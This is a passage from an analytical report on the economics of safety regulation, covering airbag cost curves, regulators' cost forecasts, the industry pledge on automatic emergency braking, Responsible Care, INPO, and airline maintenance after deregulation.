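Buyers did not necessarily pay these amounts. Abeles and colleagues compared list prices from one year to the next for models sold between 1988 and 1998. After inflation, prices rose by an average of $861 when a driver's airbag became standard and $606 when neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes became standard. The $255 difference is close to the teardown estimates, but for cars under $15,000 it was only $7. Carmakers seem to have recovered more of the cost from buyers of expensive cars, although the samples were small and chance could explain the pattern.

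### Economies of scale and experience

In the prices of the time, the Tempo's airbag cost $815 at 25,000 units a year and $258 at 350,000. That is a 14-fold increase in volume, or about 3.8 doublings, so the average effect of one doubling is

(258 / 815)^(1/3.8) ≈ 0.74

Each doubling therefore cut the cost by about 26 percent. The starting figure equals Ford's list price for the option, so it may have come from the price list and not from the engineers. Ford lost money at that price, so the true cost was probably higher. The same study put a Mercedes airbag at $443 for 150,000 units and $325 for 350,000, or 22 percent less per doubling.

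Economies of scale shrink as volume grows. Predictions that airbag suppliers gave Congress in 1979 imply that the cost of the driver's bag and inflator would fall by about 28 percent with each doubling of volume between 13,000 and 100,000 units, but by only 11 percent per doubling between 200,000 and 900,000.

An economy of scale depends on how many units a firm makes in a year. A factory built for 350,000 airbags has most of this advantage from the start. Learning depends on how many units people have ever made, because workers, managers and designers improve with practice. An experience curve describes this relationship:

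Y = A × X^b

Here Y is the cost of the latest unit, X is the total number made so far, A is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that determines how fast the cost falls. For a pair of airbags, Abeles and colleagues put A at $10,051 and b at about −0.2 in their middle estimate, so each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about 13 percent. The 3.5-millionth pair would cost about $528 and the 7-millionth about $461. They had few data points and offered the curve only as an illustration.

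The Ford studies help separate the effect of higher volume from that of later improvements. The cost of a driver's airbag fell by $1,053 in 2002 dollars between the Tempo, at an assumed volume of 25,000 units, and the Taurus. The first $843 came from assuming a higher volume for the same Tempo airbag. The remaining $210 came later, although the assumed volume was slightly lower, so it must reflect learning, better designs and cheaper parts from suppliers who by then served the whole industry.

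### Do regulators usually overestimate costs?

Since 1981, American agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of every major rule they propose (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*). They don't have to check most of those estimates later. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found 25 environmental and workplace rules for which they could compare the regulator's forecast with a later study. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25 percent of it.

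| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Quantity of pollution or exposure reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared predicted and measured costs for 28 rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of 3. The abstract of an earlier version, which covered fewer rules, gives six underestimates of total cost, but that appears to be the figure for unit costs.

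The total cost of a mandate can fall below the forecast because firms did less than the regulator expected. Suppose a regulator predicts that 1,000 factories will each spend $100,000, for a total of $100 million. If only 600 comply and each spends $150,000, the total is $90 million, which is below the forecast even though each complying factory spent 50% more than predicted.

In 1976, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, issued a rule on coke ovens. Industry spent much less on it than OSHA had predicted, largely because many plants did not fully comply. Factories that handled lead also spent less than expected. They gave workers protective gear instead of installing the equipment OSHA had assumed they would, and lead levels in the air stayed high. Between them, OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated unit costs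 for six rules and underestimated them for six.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is a clearer case of overestimation. In 1974 OSHA sharply limited workers' exposure to it, and the direct cost of compliance was 20 to 25 percent of OSHA's forecast. Within a year of the rule, a company began to sell a "stripping" process that reduced exposure and also improved production of PVC resin.

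Agencies can also underestimate costs. NHTSA's rule requiring a third, high-mounted centre brake lamp on cars cost about twice what the agency had forecast. Harrington and colleagues mention it only in a footnote because their study covered environmental and workplace rules.

Regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that let firms trade pollution permits or charged people for causing harm. Firms had many ways to respond to these rules, which made the cheapest one hard to predict. Economists like to study such rules, so they make up a much larger share of the sample than of regulation as a whole.

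Harrington and colleagues suggest several other reasons for high forecasts. A regulator often has to show that a rule is feasible with existing technology, so it bases the estimate on that technology even if firms later find something cheaper. Firms complain about estimates that are too low but have no reason to correct those that are too high. Agencies also tend to relax a rule shortly before they issue it, sometimes without recalculating the cost, in which case the rule costs less than forecast but also gives the public less protection.

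### How unbiased forecasts can usually be too high

Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that counts like these do not prove bias. An unbiased forecast is right on average, but it can still be too high for most rules if a few turn out to be extremely expensive.

If nine of ten similar rules will cost $70 million each and one will cost $370 million, but nobody can tell in advance which one, an unbiased forecaster will predict the average, $100 million, for each. Nine forecasts will be too high and one much too low, but their $1 billion total will be correct.

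Costs may well follow such a pattern because the total is a unit cost multiplied by a quantity, and occasionally both are high, which makes the total very high. Simpson gives the example of two quantities that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25 but falls below that about 60 percent of the time.

Simpson also objects to averaging the ratio of predicted to actual costs. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the forecast is 100. The ratio will be either 2 or 0.67, and its average is 1.33, so an unbiased forecast looks a third too high.

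This argument fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Simpson cites a 2005 review in which the White House budget office compared predicted and actual costs for 40 rules. It found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 forecasts that were about right, so the errors split close to 60–40. Harrington and colleagues found 12 overestimates of total cost and 2 underestimates. If each error had a 60 percent chance of being an overestimate, a result that lopsided would occur only about one time in 25. Either costs are more skewed than in Simpson's example, or the sample is unusual, or the forecasts really were biased.

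Simpson then tested for bias directly, with 18 rules that had usable figures. If forecasts are unbiased, a rule that costs a dollar more should on average have a forecast a dollar higher. The actual figure was 95 cents, a difference that chance could explain. But eight of the rules were Dutch and only one came from the EPA. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to find bias in such limited data is not strong evidence that there is none. Individual forecasts were clearly inaccurate, ranging from a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times as much.

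This defence applies to regulators, who may have no reason to exaggerate costs. Simpson notes that an earlier review of twelve rules looked mainly at forecasts from industry, which does have a reason to exaggerate. The review found that the forecasts for eleven of the rules were more than double the actual cost.

### What vehicle safety standards add to the price of a car

*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) combines decades of teardown studies for NHTSA. Simons estimates that safety technologies linked to federal standards added $2,428 to the average 2019 passenger car, in 2019 dollars, or about 9.2 percent of its cost. For light trucks and vans, the figure was $2,269, or 5.9 percent. He assumes that costs fall with experience, at a rate based on five safety technologies that engineers had taken apart more than once.

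These totals include spending on features that carmakers adopted voluntarily. NHTSA classes a technology as voluntary if it was in production by the September before regulators proposed the standard. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) put the cost of all these technologies from 1968 to 2019 at more than $1 trillion, including the extra fuel that heavier vehicles burn, and attribute 56 percent of it to the standards. Like Kahane's division of the lives saved, this split does not estimate what carmakers would have done without the standards.

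### How far mandates make safety cheaper

Costs often fall after a mandate for reasons largely unrelated to it. American textile mills met OSHA's cotton-dust rule cheaply partly because foreign competition had pushed them to modernize. Before the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations would cost up to $1,500 a ton, but by early 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Smoke-cleaning equipment worked better than expected, and permit trading encouraged firms to find cheap reductions. But railway deregulation had also made it easier to ship low-sulphur coal to eastern power stations. This and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about 2 million tons even without the law.

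Delaying an expected mandate can also lower the cost of complying, because companies use the time to look for cheaper methods, though people remain unprotected while they wait. American regulators spent two years preparing a rule on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and companies searched hard for substitutes during that time. In 1986, there was no commercial method for producing the substitute that later replaced a CFC in most new car air conditioners. If the rule had taken effect at once, it would probably have cost nearly as much as early forecasts predicted.

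The price of airbags kept falling after every new American car had them and the growth from the mandate had ended. The producer price index for airbag parts fell by about 8 percent between the end of 1999 and 2002. Mercedes's 1991 price cut in Britain also came without a mandate there, but suppliers already had a large American market that regulation had helped to create.

Higher volume accounts for about four fifths of the measured fall in airbag costs, if the Tempo's $815 starting figure is roughly right. A carmaker could have reached that volume without a law by making airbags standard on its popular models. But optional airbags never sold in anything near that volume. GM's option had failed, and Ford sold only 13,471 cars with them in the 1988 model year. The passive-restraint rule and the later airbag mandate therefore probably caused most of the fall.

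## Safety commitments that a whole industry makes together

Even without a law, competitors can promise to adopt a safety feature at about the same time. Twenty carmakers did so with automatic emergency braking, and nearly every new American car now has it, although no federal requirement is yet in force. Chemical makers and nuclear power companies have tried the same approach, with very different results.

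### How a joint promise works

In the earlier example, a feature costs $25 and the average buyer values it at $10. A carmaker that made it standard on its own gave up $15 a car, while a mandate let every firm charge $2,025 and keep its $100 profit. A joint promise has the same effect as the mandate if every firm keeps it.

But each firm can now earn more by breaking the commitment. While its rivals charge $2,025, a firm that leaves the feature out can charge $2,015 without losing the average buyer, and earn $115. If buyers can't tell that the feature is missing, the firm can charge the full $2,025 and earn $125. Cheating is therefore most profitable when the risk is latent and nobody inspects the product.

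In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes three ways such schemes go wrong. Under adverse selection, the firms with the worst records are the most eager to join because they gain the most from the group's good reputation. Under moral hazard, members have less reason to improve once they share that reputation. Free riders stay out of the scheme but benefit when the public thinks better of the industry.

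### The pledge on automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) persuaded ten carmakers to commit to it in September 2015 and ten more by March 2016. The twenty companies sold more than 99 percent of new cars in the United States. They promised to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of their vehicles with a weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds in the production year starting in September 2022, and to include vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. NHTSA estimated that this would make AEB standard three years sooner than a regulation could, according to MotorWeek's *20 Automakers Commit to make Automatic Emergency Braking Standard on New Vehicles*.

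The required performance was modest. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could approach an obstacle at 25 mph, hit it at 15 mph and still qualify. The carmakers themselves attested that their systems met this standard.

Progress reports from NHTSA and IIHS give the percentage of each maker's lighter vehicles that had qualifying AEB. Each year ends in August.

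| Maker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
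| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

The cost of the equipment can't explain why some carmakers fitted automatic emergency braking to a larger share of their cars than others in 2017. Luxury makers mostly led, as they had with airbags, but Porsche fitted it to none of its cars, while Toyota fitted it to more than half.

The pledge set no interim targets, and some firms used nearly all the time they had. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis raised the share of its vehicles with autobrake from 43 to 96 percent in one year. GM's share rose from 73 to 98 percent the year after. All 20 makers met the first deadline, though no contract or fine obliged them to.

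Publicity probably helped. Anyone could look up each company's share, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, which helped monitor the pledge, criticised Fiat Chrysler by name in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). IIHS also ran its own braking tests, so a company that made false claims about performance ran some risk of being caught.

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make AEB compulsory, and the late jumps in adoption at Stellantis and GM came after that, which makes it harder to credit the pledge alone. The best evidence that the pledge increased adoption is a comparison in NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Stability control and rear-view systems reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while NHTSA just recommended them in its ratings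 programme, whereas AEB, which had both ratings and a pledge, reached about 90 percent of vehicles built in 2022. The comparison is suggestive at best because it covers only three features.

Carmakers were slower to protect people outside their customers' cars. The second deadline applied to a company's whole output, with no separate target for heavy pickups and vans, the vehicles that most endanger other road users. A firm whose heavy vehicles were 4 percent of its production could leave AEB out of all of them. By late 2023, GM had already met the second goal with AEB on just 6 percent of its heavier vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Stellantis was the last company to reach the second goal, in the production year that ended in August 2026, and it equipped all its heavier vehicles.

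### What AEB achieved, and the fight over a stricter rule

The largest study of AEB is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), by the research organisation MITRE. Using data from carmakers and NHTSA, it found that vehicles with AEB had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. Many systems now far exceed the pledge's minimum, which IIHS attributes partly to its own tougher tests.

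Systems that also detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect, cutting frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 percent. IIHS had earlier estimated a 25 to 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, a somewhat narrower category.

NHTSA decided in 2024 that the pledge was not enough, because most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. Its new standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA doubted that ratings alone would spread pedestrian braking as fast as they had spread ordinary AEB, because it protects people outside the car.

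NHTSA predicted that the rule would save at least 362 lives and cost $354 million a year. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the cost at about $23 per vehicle. This covers only improvements to the automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems that carmakers were already fitting. NHTSA assumed that every vehicle would need new software, at about $18 each, and that 5 percent would also need a second sensor, at about $93 each. It had at first assumed that software alone would be enough for every vehicle.

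The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued over NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025. It argued that no available technology could reliably avoid contact at 62 mph (CBT News, *Automakers challenge NHTSA’s automatic emergency braking mandate in court*). Its president had also complained that the rule would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. The court put the case on hold in February at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

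On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites early tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had called the standard practicable, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided contact in its tests. Both findings can be right, since getting some cars to pass some tests is much easier than getting every car to pass them all. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), a safety group called the delay unnecessary. The proposal was still open for comment in early December 2026.

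If NHTSA's $23 figure is roughly right, the industry went to court over a far smaller sum than the airbag had cost it. But carmakers had reasons to sue besides the average cost. A car that fails a federal standard can't legally be sold, whereas missing a voluntary target causes a company some embarrassment. A voluntary pledge can also cover the whole market only if the slowest firms join, so it tends to be set at a level they can reach.

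### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes arise in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. Canada's chemical makers began one such code, Responsible Care, in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

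American members had to adopt the association's codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. In the early years they reported their own progress without outside checks, and the association expelled no member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American factories, owned by some 1,500 firms, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

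Members' emissions fell, but Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member could therefore truthfully advertise its progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed factories until 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that joined the programme. They found that members' factories emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable factories of non-members, in a period when emissions across the sample fell by about 4 percent a year. The correction depends on assumptions about why firms joined, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure.

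In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. The contrast fits the adoption condition. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so preventing one raises l, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

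In 2002 the American association replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a new security programme. It later required members to hire independent auditors to certify the management system too. Auditors could now find members that had written a policy but not acted on it. But they certify that a company has procedures, without measuring its emissions. The data in the studies above end before these changes, so they show how badly the programme worked without outside checks, but not whether certification fixed it.

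### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, American utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and police standards for running reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor and could shut one down, so Arbel is only partly right to offer INPO as a case in which an industry's safety culture came before regulation.

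The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to inspect each U.S. nuclear plant about every two years. It grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A company that runs a plant badly therefore pays higher premiums and loses standing among its peers, even if the plant has no accident.

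Joseph Rees (1994) called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every nuclear utility could expect new rules and public opposition if any of them had another serious accident. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute when the damage from one owner's accident exceeds its insurance. So each utility had a direct financial interest in how its peers ran their plants.

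Even so, peer pressure alone was sometimes not enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then bluntly told the owner's board that the company's managers were at fault, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's authority depended on the regulator behind it.

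Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. The utilities had an advantage that carmakers lack. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s, so a utility that spent heavily on safety did not lose business to a cheaper rival, and state regulators generally let utilities recover approved costs from their customers.

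### Conditions that made joint promises hold

Fear of regulation and a shared reputation were not enough to make Responsible Care members improve their emissions faster than other firms after Bhopal. The programme lacked someone outside each company who could check its performance and impose consequences for poor results. Carmakers, by contrast, faced published figures and independent tests, and utilities faced inspectors and an insurer. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with clear and impartial checks, often by third parties.

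The share of the industry that joined also mattered. The braking pledge included almost the whole market and INPO included every utility with a working reactor, so few rivals could undercut the members. By contrast, many chemical firms never joined Responsible Care.

Cost seems to have affected what firms promised more than whether they kept their promises. Carmakers agreed to low-speed braking that many could already build, but resisted a standard that demanded much more. INPO's members accepted expensive improvements, but they could pass on the cost and would share the losses from an accident. Where the harm fell mainly on outsiders, as with factory emissions and heavy pickups without AEB, some firms did very little until someone measured that harm separately.

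## Airline maintenance after deregulation in 1978

Until 1978, American airlines were sheltered from price competition, much like the nuclear utilities that belonged to INPO. The federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline fares and routes and decided who could enter the business. Congress then ended those controls but left the safety rules in force.

Airline maintenance is a good test of how price competition affects safety because it is a recurring expense. An airline can inspect its aircraft a little less often each year without passengers noticing, whereas a carmaker can't remove an airbag from a car it has already sold.

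### What the Act changed

The Airline Deregulation Act let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. The number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, according to Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. Many did not last. More than 175 airlines filed for bankruptcy between 1982 and 2005, according to *Have the Major U.S. Air Carriers Finally Turned the Corner?*

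The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set standards for pilot training, flight operations and maintenance. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988) explains that every airline had to run a comprehensive maintenance programme. This made the law largely a management-based standard. Airlines could get FAA approval to lengthen the interval between inspections of a part. A man quoted in The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) said the interval was "whatever the inspector and the airline agree makes sense".

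This system needed inspectors, but the FAA's inspection staff kept shrinking until 1984. Moses and Savage report that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. The FAA acknowledged that it had left most routine inspection undone while it was busy certifying new airlines. In 1984 it began a nationwide inspection to catch up, but a review panel found deficiencies in more than 40 percent of the inspectors' reports.

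### Accident rates before and after 1978

Flying became safer after 1978 by almost every measure. The first row of the table comes from Moses and Savage, and the other rows come from studies summarised in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991).

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per departure, large jet airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–87 | −36% |
| Accidents per departure, established airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | −54% |
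| The same, accidents that began with equipment failure | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | −71% |
| Passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) | −66% |

After deregulation in 1978, accidents from equipment failure fell faster than other accidents. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, these accidents should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly than the rest.

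Accident rates had been falling for decades before deregulation as airlines adopted jets, radar and better training simulators, so their continued fall doesn't prove that deregulation was harmless. They might have fallen even faster under the old controls. Rose looked for a break in the trend at 1978 and found none. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated the test with data up to 1996 and also found none. But when he projected the 1960–78 trend forward, he found the accident rate had levelled off around 1980 and stayed well above the projection. He doubts that deregulation was the cause, because airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and nothing since had improved safety as much as the arrival of jets.

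Accidents are also a late and imprecise sign of poor maintenance. An airline can have more engine shutdowns for years without a crash, and a failing airline may still benefit for a while from having trained its crews and maintained its aircraft well in better times. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, about half the pilots said their aircraft had too many postponed repairs. The union was not neutral, but pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to report a decline in maintenance.

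The most direct evidence comes from engine records. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that after deregulation airlines ran their engines longer between major overhauls, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often. The airlines had apparently saved money by cutting maintenance the engines did not need. An earlier version of the study covered only 42 engines at seven airlines, so it could have missed a small increase in failures.

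In 1978 the FAA tightened maintenance, equipment and pilot-training rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Savage attributes most of the decline to the larger turboprop aircraft that replaced piston-engined ones. Rose emphasises the rules, because much of the decline was in accidents caused by equipment failure and pilot error.

### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

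The best-known test of whether financial pressure makes airlines less safe is by Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*. It covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × profit margin + other factors)

The profit margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not lower it. The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, and the year.

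Rose estimated b at about −0.97. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. If profit had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about one time in 14. The link became stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. The same airline had more accidents after its less profitable years, which is hard to explain by good managers both earning profits and preventing accidents.

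The effect was concentrated in smaller airlines. Rose also studied incidents, dangerous events that fall short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table shows the estimated effect of a 5-point fall in profit margin, based on comparing each airline with itself over time.

| Average departures per year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | +15% | +23% |
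| 75,000 to 225,000 | +9% | +15% |
| Over 225,000 | +3% | −4% |

For the largest airlines, chance could explain the accident figure. There is too little accident data to prove that the three groups differ, but the incident data show a clear difference. Airlines report many incidents themselves, and struggling airlines may leave more of them out. If so, the link between financial trouble and incidents is stronger than the data show.

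Nobody could detect a 15 percent rise in accident risk by watching one airline. An airline with 50,000 departures a year would have an accident about every six years at the average rate, and about every five years at the higher rate.

Earlier studies had found no clear link between airlines' finances and safety. Golbe (1986) compared 11 major airlines in the 1960s and found slightly more accidents at the profitable ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Graham and Bowes (1979) found little connection between an airline's finances and its accidents or maintenance spending. Rose points out that these studies had data on few accidents and covered mainly the biggest airlines, for which Rose also found no clear effect.

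Savage also objects that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. This objection is weaker against the incident results, which all date from the 1980s.

Later studies still conflict. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially small regional ones, which Rose had mostly left out. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern among 110 airlines in 26 countries. But Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, modelled safety spending as a separate step between finances and accidents. They found that safety spending reduced accidents, but that an airline's financial condition affected neither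 its safety spending nor its accidents. Financial condition seems likely to have a modest effect on safety at smaller airlines, but the evidence for an effect at the largest is weak.

Savage used Rose's results in a rough estimate of the total harm. He attributes 2.5 extra deaths a year to airlines recently in bankruptcy, 1.3 to new airlines, and 5 to 8 to the replacement of jets by commuter aircraft on minor routes. He compares these 9 to 12 deaths with 200 to 300 lives saved each year because lower fares and more frequent flights led people to fly instead of drive.

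### What a crash costs an airline

The fall in an airline's share price after a crash gives a rough estimate of what the airline loses, including both accident losses and damage to its reputation (l and r in the adoption condition). Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. According to Rose's summary, in the 62 accidents with passengers aboard, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day. The average loss over two days was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance covered most direct costs. Crashes before deregulation had no measurable effect on demand. After 13 crashes that followed deregulation, the airlines lost perhaps 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, though that drop could be due to chance.

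This penalty is weak. At the rates Savage gives for 1992 to 1996, an airline with 200,000 departures a year would have a fatal crash about once in 15 years. If it cut maintenance enough to double that risk, its shareholders would lose an average of about $800,000 more a year, at $12 million a crash. The cut would be profitable if it saved more than this, even though it would kill three or four more passengers in an average year.

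The penalty for a crash may also come too late to deter an airline from cutting maintenance, because the airline saves money at once, while a crash may happen years later or never. Shareholders of an airline close to bankruptcy have little to lose, although a crash would also lower the price a buyer might pay for the company.

Rose cautions that reputation may still matter. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so they may learn little about an airline from one crash. They might react much more strongly to proof that an airline had neglected safety.

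### ValuJet 592 and contracted-out work

In 1988 GAO listed warning signs that the FAA could use to decide which airlines to inspect most closely. The signs included rapid expansion and heavy use of outside contractors for maintenance. ValuJet, a low-fare airline founded in 1993, relied heavily on maintenance contractors and grew from two aircraft to about fifty in less than three years. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard.

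The fire began with chemical oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from three other ValuJet aircraft because they had passed their 12-year shelf life, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1996). The generators lacked the plastic caps that should have covered their firing pins, and the label wrongly described them as empty. ValuJet staff loaded five boxes of them into the forward hold.

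The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed SabreTech for the packing and labelling, and ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor. It also blamed the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of hold.

The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that a federal grand jury later accused SabreTech and three employees of putting the company's "short-term business and monetary interests" ahead of safety. A trial jury convicted the company of mishandling hazardous materials but acquitted it of conspiracy. It also acquitted the two employees who stood trial. The evidence of deliberate cost-cutting is therefore weaker than the evidence of poor supervision.

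The missing caps would have cost very little. Supervising the work cost more, and was harder because ValuJet had contracted it out. SabreTech's workers handled the generators, but the danger fell on ValuJet's passengers and crew, and SabreTech would lose only as much as its customers or the courts could recover from it. ValuJet lost far more than one would expect from the share-price studies. It had to stop flying for several months and later took the name AirTran.

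### Alaska Airlines 261 and stretched intervals

On 31 January 2000, an MD-83 flown by Alaska Airlines, an established airline that was not close to bankruptcy, dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A long screw in the tail, called a jackscrew, adjusted the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, which helps control whether the nose points up or down. The threads of the nut around the screw had worn away.

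The NTSB found that Alaska Airlines had not greased the jackscrew enough. Between 1987 and 1996 the airline had lengthened the lubrication interval from 500 flight hours to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. It had also lengthened the interval between checks for wear, and the FAA approved both changes. Together they were worse than either alone, because a missed greasing now caused more wear and mechanics had fewer chances to find it.

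Alaska defended the longer lubrication interval by citing "demonstrated reliability", but the threads can wear for years while the tail works normally, so a record without failures is weak evidence of how much metal remains. Kennet's engine study was a better test of longer intervals because in-flight shutdowns can be counted and are far more common than crashes.

Mechanics could measure wear in the jackscrew assembly directly. A new assembly has a gap of less than 0.010 inch between the threads, and an airline must replace the $80,000 assembly when the gap exceeds 0.040 inch, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine. After the crash, the FAA ordered inspections of similar aircraft. The inspections found two more badly worn nuts, both on Alaska's planes.

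Many competitors greased their jackscrews more often than Alaska Airlines did, so price competition alone can't explain Alaska's choice. The FAA had in effect allowed each airline its own minimum greasing frequency. *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (The Seattle Times, 2002) reported that the NTSB also found FAA oversight of Alaska had been deficient for "at least several years".

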